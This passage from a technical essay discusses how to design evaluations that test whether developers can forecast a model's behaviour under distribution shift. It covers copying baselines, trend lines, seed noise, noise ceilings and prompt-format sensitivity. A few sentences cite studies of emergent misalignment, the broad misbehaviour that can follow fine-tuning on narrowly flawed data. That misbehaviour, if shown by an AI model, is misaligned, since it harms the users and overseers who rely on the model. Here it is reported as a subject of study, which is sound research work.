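A more direct method is to keep close neighbours of the test cases out of the initial set. Databases of materials often contain many variants of the same compound, and a random split puts variants on both sides. According to *Clustering Superconductors Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2022), random splits give unrealistically high scores on such data. The usual remedy is leave-one-cluster-out validation, which *Data-Driven Materials Discovery and Synthesis using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) credits to Meredig and colleagues. Researchers group the cases by similarity, train a model on all the groups but one, test it on the group left out, and repeat this for each group.

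*Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (2022) compared the two methods on a model that sorted about 16,300 materials into three ranges of the temperature at which they become superconducting. When whole clusters were held out, the model overfitted severely and its accuracy varied much more between clusters. An average over clusters can hide this variation, so an administrator should report each cluster's score.

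*Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) describes a variant that splits the cases by the result itself, so that the forecaster sees one part of the range and has to predict another. Nearest-neighbour averaging must fail at this because an average of known results can't lie outside their range. If every initial score is below 60%, it can't forecast 75%. A fitted trend line can, so beating nearest-neighbour averaging on this kind of split shows little unless the forecaster also beats a trend baseline.

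The BIG-bench study by Ye and colleagues is the best early example of harder splits for language models. They split the records in five ways, which differ in how similar the closest record a forecaster could have seen was to the one being predicted. With harder splits, the variation explained fell from over 95% to 86%.

| What they kept together | Closest record the forecaster could have seen |
|---|---|
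| Nothing (random split) | The same model on the same task, with a different number of worked examples in the prompt |
| Model family, size and task | Another size of model from the same family, on the same task |
| Model family, task and number of examples | The same model on the same task, but with a different number of examples for every size |
| Model family and task | The same task with another family, or another task with the same family |
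| A whole block of families and tasks | As above, but with none of the held-out families tested on any of the held-out tasks |

The forecasts got gradually worse and more variable as the researchers held out larger groups. Even in the hardest setting, every family and every task still appeared in the training records, so this did not test the forecasts on wholly unfamiliar tasks.

The study also included two nearest-neighbour baselines. One averaged the scores of the most similar models on the same task, and the other averaged the same model's scores on the most similar tasks. On the random split, both did much worse than a neural network or boosted decision trees. Ye and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the baselines used a model's size only to tell models apart, which looks like another case of a poor representation. The baselines treated a model with 8 billion parameters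 as no closer to one with 10 billion than to one with 500 billion, unless their scores happened to be similar.

Some results that seem to require insight turned out to be easy to forecast from the records. One arithmetic task was known for a sudden jump in performance once models passed a certain size, yet it was among the most predictable of the 313 tasks. Ye and colleagues think the forecaster's training records already included the jump for other models, or for other numbers of examples. The forecaster also predicted several jumps that did not happen.

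### When copying rivals trained forecasters

A router is a program that sends each question to whichever language model is likely to answer it well at a reasonable price. It must forecast which models will succeed, so research on routers provides a large-scale comparison between copying the outcomes of similar known cases and using more sophisticated methods.

*Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) compared nearest-neighbour routers with linear models, neural networks and other learned routers on ten text benchmarks. It scored each router by the area under a curve of answer quality against cost, with a maximum of 100. Choosing a model at random averaged 40.35, and a perfect router 64.91. Averaging over the 100 nearest questions scored 52.68, compared with 53.14 for a linear model, 51.71 for a plain neural network and 51.82 for a more complex network built on a graph of questions and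 models.

The number of neighbours mattered greatly. With only 10, the average fell to 49.23, and the score on one benchmark was 39.67, slightly worse than choosing at random (41.98). With 100 neighbours, the score on that benchmark was 56.18, so someone who had tried only k = 10 would have wrongly concluded that similarity was useless on it.

Later comparisons gave similar results. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), learned routers were barely better than copying at ranking the models that would answer correctly above those that would not, with a gain of at most 0.006 on any of five benchmarks. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 data sets, found that most methods performed about equally well and that changing the embedding made little difference. All of them remained far behind a perfect router, but a perfect router picks the model after seeing which ones answered correctly,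 so some of that gap may be due to luck that no forecaster could have predicted.

Copying from known cases also continued to work when Li took those cases from one data set and the test cases from another. The 100-neighbour router lost 2.63 points, and the learned routers lost between 3.33 and 6.67. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose embedding forecaster fell below chance on new benchmarks. The likely explanation is that routing is easier. A router only has to identify which models are good value, and that probably changes less from subject to subject than whether a particular model will solve a particular question.

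Li recommends a check that an administrator could run on the initial results alone. The administrator measures the distance between the embeddings of pairs of questions and sees whether nearby questions get similar results across models. On two benchmarks, the correlations between distance and agreement were −0.815 and −0.875. If the correlation is this strong, copying results from similar questions will probably do well on any test set close to the initial one, so the administrator should look for a larger shift.

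### Trend baselines

A forecaster can also succeed without understanding, by extrapolating from earlier models' scores. If earlier models have taken both the initial and the test evaluations, the administrator can plot their test scores against their initial scores, fit a line, and use it to predict a new model's test score from its initial score.

In image recognition, this works remarkably well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained over 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on images like its training data with its accuracy on images from a different source. The relation is close to a straight line after a probit transform:

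Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The constants a and b depend on the shift. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with an original accuracy of 84.1% should get Φ(0.5) = 69.1% on the new images, and one with 97.7% should get Φ(1.5) = 93.3%. The first loses 15 points and the second about 4, so subtracting ten points would give the wrong accuracy for both.

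On a re-creation of the CIFAR-10 test set, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, the line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models. It held for old and new architectures and for different amounts of training data and lengths of training. Forecasting another model's accuracy on the new test set to within a percentage point would therefore not have shown any insight into that model.

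There are several exceptions:

- On slides of tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.
- When the researchers added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. With noise that had the same statistical structure as the images, it explained 93%.
- On wildlife photographs from new cameras, models that had first trained on a large general collection of images followed a different line from models trained from scratch.
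- Models trained only on that general collection also left the usual line on re-creations of CIFAR-10. They followed a different one, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when to expect a line. There are two classes of data, each a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions with spread σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves their centres by β in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the transformed accuracies then lie near a line of slope α/γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the departure from it is no more than

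(β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d),

which shrinks as d grows. The theory also suggests why the line can fail. Extra training data may contain information about the direction of the shift, or the noise may change the shape of the clouds and not just their size. An administrator who wants to defeat a trend baseline could look for shifts of these kinds.

Errors in the training data can also break the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows this with handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but did so less reliably in the test. When some training labels were wrong and the models trained until they fitted even those, the usual linear relation disappeared, but it persisted when training stopped earlier.

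Fitting the line normally requires correct answers for the test set, but there is a way round this. Two models agree on a question when they give the same answer, and nobody needs to know the right answer to measure that. Saxena, Kim and colleagues, in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, use the finding that, where accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of models often follows the same one:

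Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(original agreement) + b.

One can therefore estimate a and b from agreement and apply them to accuracy. For fine-tuned copies of one large model, how well this works depends on how the copies differ. When each copy's final layer started from different random values, the average error in estimated accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 14.64% of the true accuracy. When the copies differed only in the order of their training data, they agreed too often on the new images and the error was 37.01%.

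This matters when deciding how much access to give a forecaster. If an administrator hid only the correct answers and let a developer run the test evaluations on several fine-tuned copies of a model, the developer might forecast the average score quite accurately using only how often the copies' answers agreed.

Some baselines suit particular shifts. For example, an administrator can use a weaker model's results on the same test as the forecast. To forecast the effects of fine-tuning, an administrator can use the similarity of value descriptions or a line fitted to a measure of the model's persona.

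### Forecasters that beat the baselines

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* compares AI forecasters with both copying and trends. The forecasters get the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings, a description and some of the code, and predict the rest of the curve. To score them, the paper divides the forecaster's error by the error from repeating the last value seen, takes the geometric mean of this ratio over 682 runs in several groups, and subtracts the result from one. Repeating the last value therefore scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1.

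On loss curves, which usually fall smoothly as a model learns, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65. A curve fitter given no information about the experiment scored 0.62, so extrapolating the trend would have achieved nearly all of that success. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. About a third of that lead came from reading the description and code.

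Access to similar runs improved forecasts a lot. One forecaster trained on past runs scored 0.79 when those included runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ in only a few settings) and 0.28 when they didn't. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the three most similar runs from other sweeps cut its error on loss curves by 39% and brought its score to 0.80. But a curve fitter that used the same three runs and the settings scored 0.82, so what the language model had learned elsewhere gave it no overall advantage here.

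In one experiment, neither method could help. The researchers trained 72 small models and froze part of the network in half of them after the first 20% of training, so the early curves contained no sign of the change. Given a description of the freezing, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs, whereas picking the run that was ahead at the time was right in 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted an effect size of 0.098, fairly close to the measured 0.116.

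This is better evidence of knowledge about mechanism than a good score on the loss curves. But the 36 successes are not independent, because every pair tested the same change with different settings and random seeds. A forecaster that knew only that freezing this part of the network does harm would get them all right. The forecaster may have learned this from published accounts of similar experiments.

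The failure to beat the last value, mentioned earlier, came from a different part of the study, which looked at AI agents doing research rather than models in training. The curves there recorded the best result an agent had reached so far, and they stay flat for long stretches and then jump. On single agent runs from eight sources, GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.11, Claude Opus 5 −0.05 and the curve fitter −0.08, all within the margin of error of 0. The two language models did better when given several runs of each task. They ranked tasks by remaining improvement with correlations of 0.72 and 0.69, compared with 0.54 for the best baseline.

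*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* reports a larger gap between an AI forecaster and copying from similar cases. Forecasters predicted the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, out of 100, from written descriptions of 1,523 evaluations reported in 2025. Always giving the average score led to an average error of 23.0 points. Copying scores from the evaluations with the most similar descriptions reduced the error only to 21.2, while GPT-5's error was 14.8. In a separate pilot, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always giving the average.

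GPT-5 clearly did more than match descriptions within this data set. But the comparison may understate how well similarity can predict results, because the nearest-neighbour baseline used a single embedding and could copy only from other cases in the collection. GPT-5 was trained on a large part of the published literature, so it could have been copying remembered scores from similar benchmarks that the baseline never saw. Its error was almost the same on evaluations from 2023 and 2024 (14.7), which suggests that it was not simply recalling the answers but doesn't rule out copying from similar benchmarks.

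### How people generalise from one answer to another

Human forecasters also use results in one case to predict results in another, in fairly regular ways. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person the model's response to a different question and asked for a new estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

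For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. To collect more informative pairs, the researchers trained a model to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and chose most later questions from its top predictions. This worked increasingly well as the survey went on. The best predictor was BERT, a small language model from 2018, which outperformed larger and newer models. It was given only the two questions and whether the first answer was correct.

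So a fairly simple program can predict when a lay forecaster will carry a result over to another question. This fits the idea that people follow rules of similarity, for example by expecting a model that can do university physics to manage elementary mathematics. It is not direct proof, since BERT could have picked up other regularities, such as which questions are harder.

These rules can mislead people about the best models. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes do a lot of harm, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people became overconfident after seeing a few good answers. An administrator could use such a program as one more baseline and include test questions on which it predicts that people will expect the wrong result. A developer who correctly forecasts the model's results on those questions has at least done better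 than a member of the public who has seen a few of its answers.

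## When is a shift too random or too flat to test anyone?

A shift can prevent forecasters from succeeding by copying the initial results and still fail to test whether they understand the model. If the outcomes depend on chance, a forecaster who understands the model will do hardly better than one who guesses. If nearly all the outcomes are the same, a forecaster who always predicts the most common outcome will be hard to beat.

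The Brier score shows what these problems have in common. Suppose that, if the administrator could repeat the whole test many times, the model would succeed at item i with probability pᵢ. The best forecast is pᵢ itself, and its expected squared error is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Someone who knows only the average success rate, p̄, and forecasts it every time can expect a score of p̄(1 − p̄). These are related by

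p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same decomposition to separate noise in a model's answers to one question from variation between questions. In a prediction evaluation, the variance of pᵢ is the most anyone can gain over a constant forecast. The table gives three invented test sets, each with two equally common kinds of item.

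| Chance of success on the two kinds of item | Constant forecast | Best possible forecast | Most anyone can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.25 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 |
| 99% and 95% | 0.0291 | 0.0287 | 0.0004 |

### Chance in training

Training involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so researchers can study their effect by repeating the training with a new seed.

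McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples. On new examples like those in training, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The copies were also tested on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Even a forecaster who knew the mean would typically have missed a single copy's score by about 17 points.

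D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from a structural flaw, where models learn the wrong rule because it works on the training data. For example, one classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Retrained copies should all share such a flaw, so a forecaster who understands the data can predict it.

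The same researchers trained an image classifier 50 times. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on heavily pixelated ones, and a model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely helped predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of models gave different labels to 51% of the images, compared with 16% of the ordinary ones, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.2 points. Average accuracy can therefore be easy to forecast even when individual answers are not, so an administrator may be able to make a noisy test usable by asking forecasters for the average.

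The same problem appears in much larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. Their average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any change to the data or the recipe produced. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser with six seeds. Its word error rate varied by 0.04 points across seeds on familiar recordings and by 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the other collection.

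Some models and tasks are more stable than this, so an administrator can't rely on a noise estimate from another test. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters, which were mostly very consistent, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike late in training, whereas smaller ones never did. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation of accuracy across five seeds was about 0.3 points on one standard task and 4.3 points on another (variances of 0.07 and 18.22).

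### Chance depends on what the forecaster can see

The differences between the BERT copies looked random to anyone who saw only their initial scores. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research, which found that the copies that generalised well and those that did not had settled in separate regions of low training error. Someone who could examine the weights could therefore have told the two groups apart.

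Yang and Park (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities, such as the distance between two of them, then fine-tuned each on a new task about angles. The fine-tuning examples never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test did. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, yet their test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 models reached 0.30.

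Choosing the tenth of models with the lowest pretraining loss would have found 2 of those 15, about as many as choosing at random. Ranking the models before fine-tuning with a linear probe, which reads information from a model's internal activations, would have put 7 of the 15 in the top tenth. Yang and Park also trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representation of the cities, which raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Imitating the good model's outputs did not help, so the representation seems to cause the difference.

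There is similar evidence about emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule to look for runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples.

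The axis of shift affects how much of this randomness a forecaster could remove. When the administrator changes the wording or the tools, the model already exists, so a forecaster with access to its weights could in principle find out which kind of model the seed produced. When the shift is a new fine-tuning run, some of the random choices have not yet been made. In Yang and Park's experiments, those choices mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models near the borderline.

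### Outcomes that hardly vary

The BERT study also contains flat results. Given "The senators were helped by the managers", nearly all the copies classified "The senators helped the managers" as following from it. No copy scored above 4% on such sentences. A forecast that reused the familiar score of 84% would have been far too high, but a forecaster who predicted a wrong answer every time would have been almost perfect without knowing any grammar.

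A small change in training data can determine whether a test's results are flat or depend on the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it further on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When 5% of the data were questions, most runs scored near zero because they couldn't answer in the right format. At 10%, the runs split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. At 10%, whether a forecast for a single run is right therefore depends mostly on the seed. The administrator could instead ask what share of runs will succeed at each mixture, since that share depends little on which seeds are used and varies widely between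 mixtures.

Two flat sets can also make a good test when combined. McCoy and colleagues included sentence pairs for which the word-overlap rule, which assumes that shared words imply the same meaning, gives the right answer. The copies averaged 96% to 99% on the three categories of such pairs, and 28%, 5% and 13% on the three categories where the rule gives the wrong answer. If the six categories have equal weight, always forecasting the overall average gives a Brier score of 0.246, and always forecasting the familiar 84% gives 0.320. A forecaster who expects the models to follow the rule, and so forecasts 1 for the first three categories and 0 for the others, gets 0.087.

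### Estimating the noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score any forecaster could reach, given the randomness in training, sampling and grading. For Brier scores it is a minimum, because lower scores are better. The administrator can estimate it from repeated runs. If a model succeeds on an item with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so the best attainable Brier score, p(1 − p), is half the rate of disagreement.

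The administrator can repeat the test in three ways:

1. Regrade: grade the same answers again.
2. Resample: have the same model answer the items again, and grade the new answers.
3. Retrain: repeat the training with a new seed, and have the new model answer the items.

Suppose the two sets of results disagree on 6% of items after regrading, 14% after resampling and 24% after retraining. The corresponding ceilings are 0.03, 0.07 and 0.12. The 0.12 ceiling applies to a forecaster who has to predict a training run that hasn't happened, or who can't tell one seed's model from another's. A forecaster who knew everything about the finished model could get down to 0.07. A grader that always makes the same mistake adds no noise, and a forecaster who knows about it can allow for it.

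More test items can't replace more training runs. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the sampling uncertainty in one fairness measure shrank ninefold, but the measure's standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation from three runs extends from about half the estimate to six times it. Clustered outcomes make the problem worse, because a small sample can miss a cluster. Three random runs from Yang and Park's 278 would miss all 15 good ones about 85% of the time.

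Even a few runs may take too much computing power. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests emergent misalignment in 104 combinations of model and dataset, with only one seed for each because more seeds would have required far more computation. Its error bars therefore leave out the variation between fine-tuning runs, and nobody can calculate a noise ceiling for new runs from these results alone.

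### Placing a forecaster between baseline and ceiling

With a baseline and a ceiling, the administrator can work out how much of the attainable improvement a forecaster achieved:

skill = (baseline score − forecaster's score) / (baseline score − best attainable score).

If the baseline scores 0.20, the best attainable score is 0.12 and the forecaster scores 0.16, the forecaster has achieved 0.04 of a possible 0.08 improvement, so skill is one half. If the forecaster could have examined the finished model, and the best attainable score was therefore 0.07, the same 0.16 would be 31% of the attainable improvement (0.04/0.13).

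In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) use this ratio to judge economic theories. They point out that 55% accuracy would be a striking success in predicting whether a share price will rise but very poor in predicting the Earth's movement. They estimate the best attainable score by grouping cases with the same observable features and forecasting each group's average outcome, which works only if each group has many cases. By this measure, a leading theory of how people value lotteries captured 95% of the predictable variation, but the best theory they tested of how people imitate random sequences captured only 24%.

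Their method gives a best attainable score of about 0.070 on the six BERT categories. The word-overlap forecaster scored 0.087, so it achieved about 90% of the possible improvement over the constant forecast. That percentage would fall if the administrator divided the sentences more finely, by grammatical construction, because a better-informed forecaster could then exploit differences within each category. A skill figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the administrator says what information the best attainable score assumes the forecaster has.

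The ratio is also unreliable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. On a 40-item test, an item given an 80% chance of success adds 0.001 to the forecaster's Brier score if it succeeds and 0.016 if it fails. If the baseline is 0.20 and the ceiling 0.19, one such failure adds more to the score than the 0.01 the forecaster could gain.

### Restrictions and control groups

Chan warns about overly strict restrictions, which can lower the ceiling because restrictions that prevent cheating can also remove information that an honest forecaster needs. The administrator could test the restrictions using a model whose rule is already known, such as one of the bracket models. If someone who knows the rule can't forecast the results under them, the restrictions are too strict.

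Chan also suggests comparing the developer's forecasts with those of an independent control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. This standard doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling. A developer who does worse than the control group probably doesn't understand how the evaluation results generalise. Both forecast the same outcomes on the same items, so a noisy test doesn't favour either in advance.

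Beating the control group is weaker evidence of understanding. If the group hasn't seen the initial results, the developer might win by copying those results as its forecasts, so the administrator still needs a nearest-neighbour baseline. A tie is hard to interpret because it could mean that the developer knows nothing useful or that no knowledge would have improved forecasts on this test.

### When the ceiling is unknown

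A failed forecast has the same ambiguity. The forecaster may have misunderstood the model, lacked necessary information or faced outcomes that nobody could have predicted. Finding a better predictor can help narrow this down. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 forecast how training a model towards one tendency would change its others. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the actual changes. Results from other models predicted those changes better, so noise can't fully explain the low correlation. But Claude hadn't seen any experimental results, so this doesn't show that it made poor use of the information it had.

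Even if researchers found no better predictor, the remaining error might not be due to chance. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that error researchers call irreducible can shrink when they gather more information or improve their measurements. Error shrank in this way when researchers examined the weights of the BERT copies.

If a developer can't predict whether a model will misbehave, a regulator deciding on a release has reason for caution, so at first it may not matter much whether the cause is ignorance or chance. The cause matters more when the regulator decides what to ask for next. A developer who lacks information can run more evaluations, but one whose training gives erratic results may need to change the training or test every new version separately.

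Chan proposes judging the reasoning behind a forecast as well as its accuracy, which would help here. A developer who forecasts 50% because they expect half of all retrained copies to fail might understand the model very well, and the administrator can check the claim by retraining the model.

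## Do changes of wording, format and language test understanding?

Changes of wording, format and language mostly don't test a forecaster's understanding. When an administrator rewords a question, changes its layout or translates it, the task stays the same, and so does the computation needed to solve it. The obvious forecast is that the result won't change, and anyone can make it by copying the initial result. If the result does change, the cause is often a quirk of one model and one format that no hypothesis would have predicted. These tests are still worth running to measure robustness, which is how stable a model's behaviour is under changes that shouldn't matter, but a prediction evaluation is meant to test the forecaster rather than the model.

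There are some exceptions, where a hypothesis about how models learn predicts which rewordings will do harm.

### Prompt formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how trivial formatting changes affected models' accuracy on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept each task's questions and worked examples the same but presented them in ten randomly chosen formats that differed in details such as capital letters, spaces, colons and whether the answer options were lettered or numbered. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. They tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

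It would have been very hard to forecast which formats would do well. The researchers looked at chains of three formats, each a single small edit away from the last. If accuracy varied smoothly with format, it would often rise or fall steadily along a chain. It did so in 32.4% of chains on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others, close to the 33.3% expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Capitalisation alone barely predicted accuracy. The separator between a label and its text was a better predictor, but only 22% of tasks had two separators with clearly different results. Formats that suited one model were only slightly more likely to suit another, so other models' results wouldn't have helped the forecast much either.

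The size of the effect was somewhat easier to predict from the model's activations. Accuracy tended to vary more between formats on tasks where a classifier could more easily tell the formats apart using just two summary dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B's activations. The correlation was 0.42 when the prompt had one worked example and 0.56 when it had five. A forecaster with access to the model might therefore have guessed which tasks were sensitive to format, without knowing which format would give the highest accuracy.

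*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) turns this into a forecasting task, in which the forecaster sees a prompt and several variations and predicts which will work. It concludes that language models can write the variations but can't tell which are the most effective.

### Sensitivity that comes from the grading

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the grading method. Many evaluations compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, or search its reply for an exact string. A correct answer in an unexpected form then counts as wrong.

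The researchers gave seven models 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. Where they could, they graded the replies both in the usual way and by asking another language model whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with the usual grading and 0.5 points with the language model as grader. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

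A forecaster who knew how the grader worked could have predicted some of the original variation. That prediction would have rested on a correct hypothesis about a mechanism in the grading script, not in the model. An administrator who wants to test what forecasters know about the model should first check the grader on reworded prompts.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark. The model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all of them on 73% of questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

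*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements. It altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. For each group of alterations, the table gives the average drop in accuracy across the benchmarks, in percentage points, from the most harmful alteration.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
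|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

These figures probably overstate the typical effect, because each comes from the worst of several alterations. The researchers also ran each test only once, so they can't separate the effect of an alteration from randomness in the model's answers. On the other hand, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that this may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Grading is less likely to explain the effect of typos, because a typo in the question doesn't change the form of the answer.

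Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy barely changes on paraphrases, so there is almost nothing to forecast in that average. Suppose one forecaster gives the original accuracy as the probability of success on every paraphrase, and another gives the exact new accuracy. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is better by only 0.0038², or about 0.00001. For word-level changes the advantage is 0.0649², or about 0.004, which is still small. A forecaster could get most of it by noticing that every model in the study lost between 6 and 10 points.

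Other results on paraphrases are mixed. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that two models with 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 points on paraphrased science questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studied a tendency rather than a capability, using prompts that ask a model what it would deal with first, such as an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when rain starts to fall on both. Across 262 paraphrased prompts, none of four models showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices. The paper notes that other kinds of rewording might have an effect.

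### Changed names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested whether models solve school mathematics problems by reasoning or by matching them to similar problems in their training data. They turned 100 questions from the popular GSM8K benchmark into templates, made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Scores fell from 87.0% on the original questions to 79.1% on the new versions for Gemma2-9b, from 96.0% to 92.7% for o1-preview, and from 95.0% to 94.9% for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers took the drops as evidence that models match problems to their training data.

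The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the original score comes from only 100 questions. With that many questions, a score of 96% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a drop of 3.3 points could be due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues argue in the ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that the comparison needs a statistical test that accounts for this uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't statistically significant under the blog post's assumptions, but they don't think extensive statistical testing adds much to their argument.

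Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the test on 20 of the open models and found a significant change in only eight. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of the four alternative prompt formats. They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounts for the significance in half of the remaining cases.

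Putting larger numbers in a question changes more than its wording, because the model has to do harder arithmetic. A forecaster who believes that models make more mistakes with longer numbers can predict which versions the model will get wrong. This would be a reasonable test of that belief about arithmetic, but it wouldn't test whether the model recognises familiar questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that seem relevant but aren't. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Models often subtracted the five. With such clauses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. The matching hypothesis predicts this failure, since similar sentences in the training data usually call for a subtraction. So does the rival hypothesis that models reasonably treat the details in a question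 as relevant. The two hypotheses make different predictions only when a clause is plainly irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of this kind. Apple had not released its clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and these reproduced the original drop almost exactly. GPT-5.5 then judged that only 117 of the 945 usable clauses were truly irrelevant. On those 117, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 points. The sample is too small to distinguish a drop of a few points from no change, but a drop of 30 points would have been obvious.

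This favours the second hypothesis, but a language model identified the ambiguous clauses, so the filter may have removed the very clauses that mislead language models. The two models that audited the clauses often classified them differently, and one kept 36% of them while the other kept 12%, but the drop disappeared with either selection.

### Reversed facts

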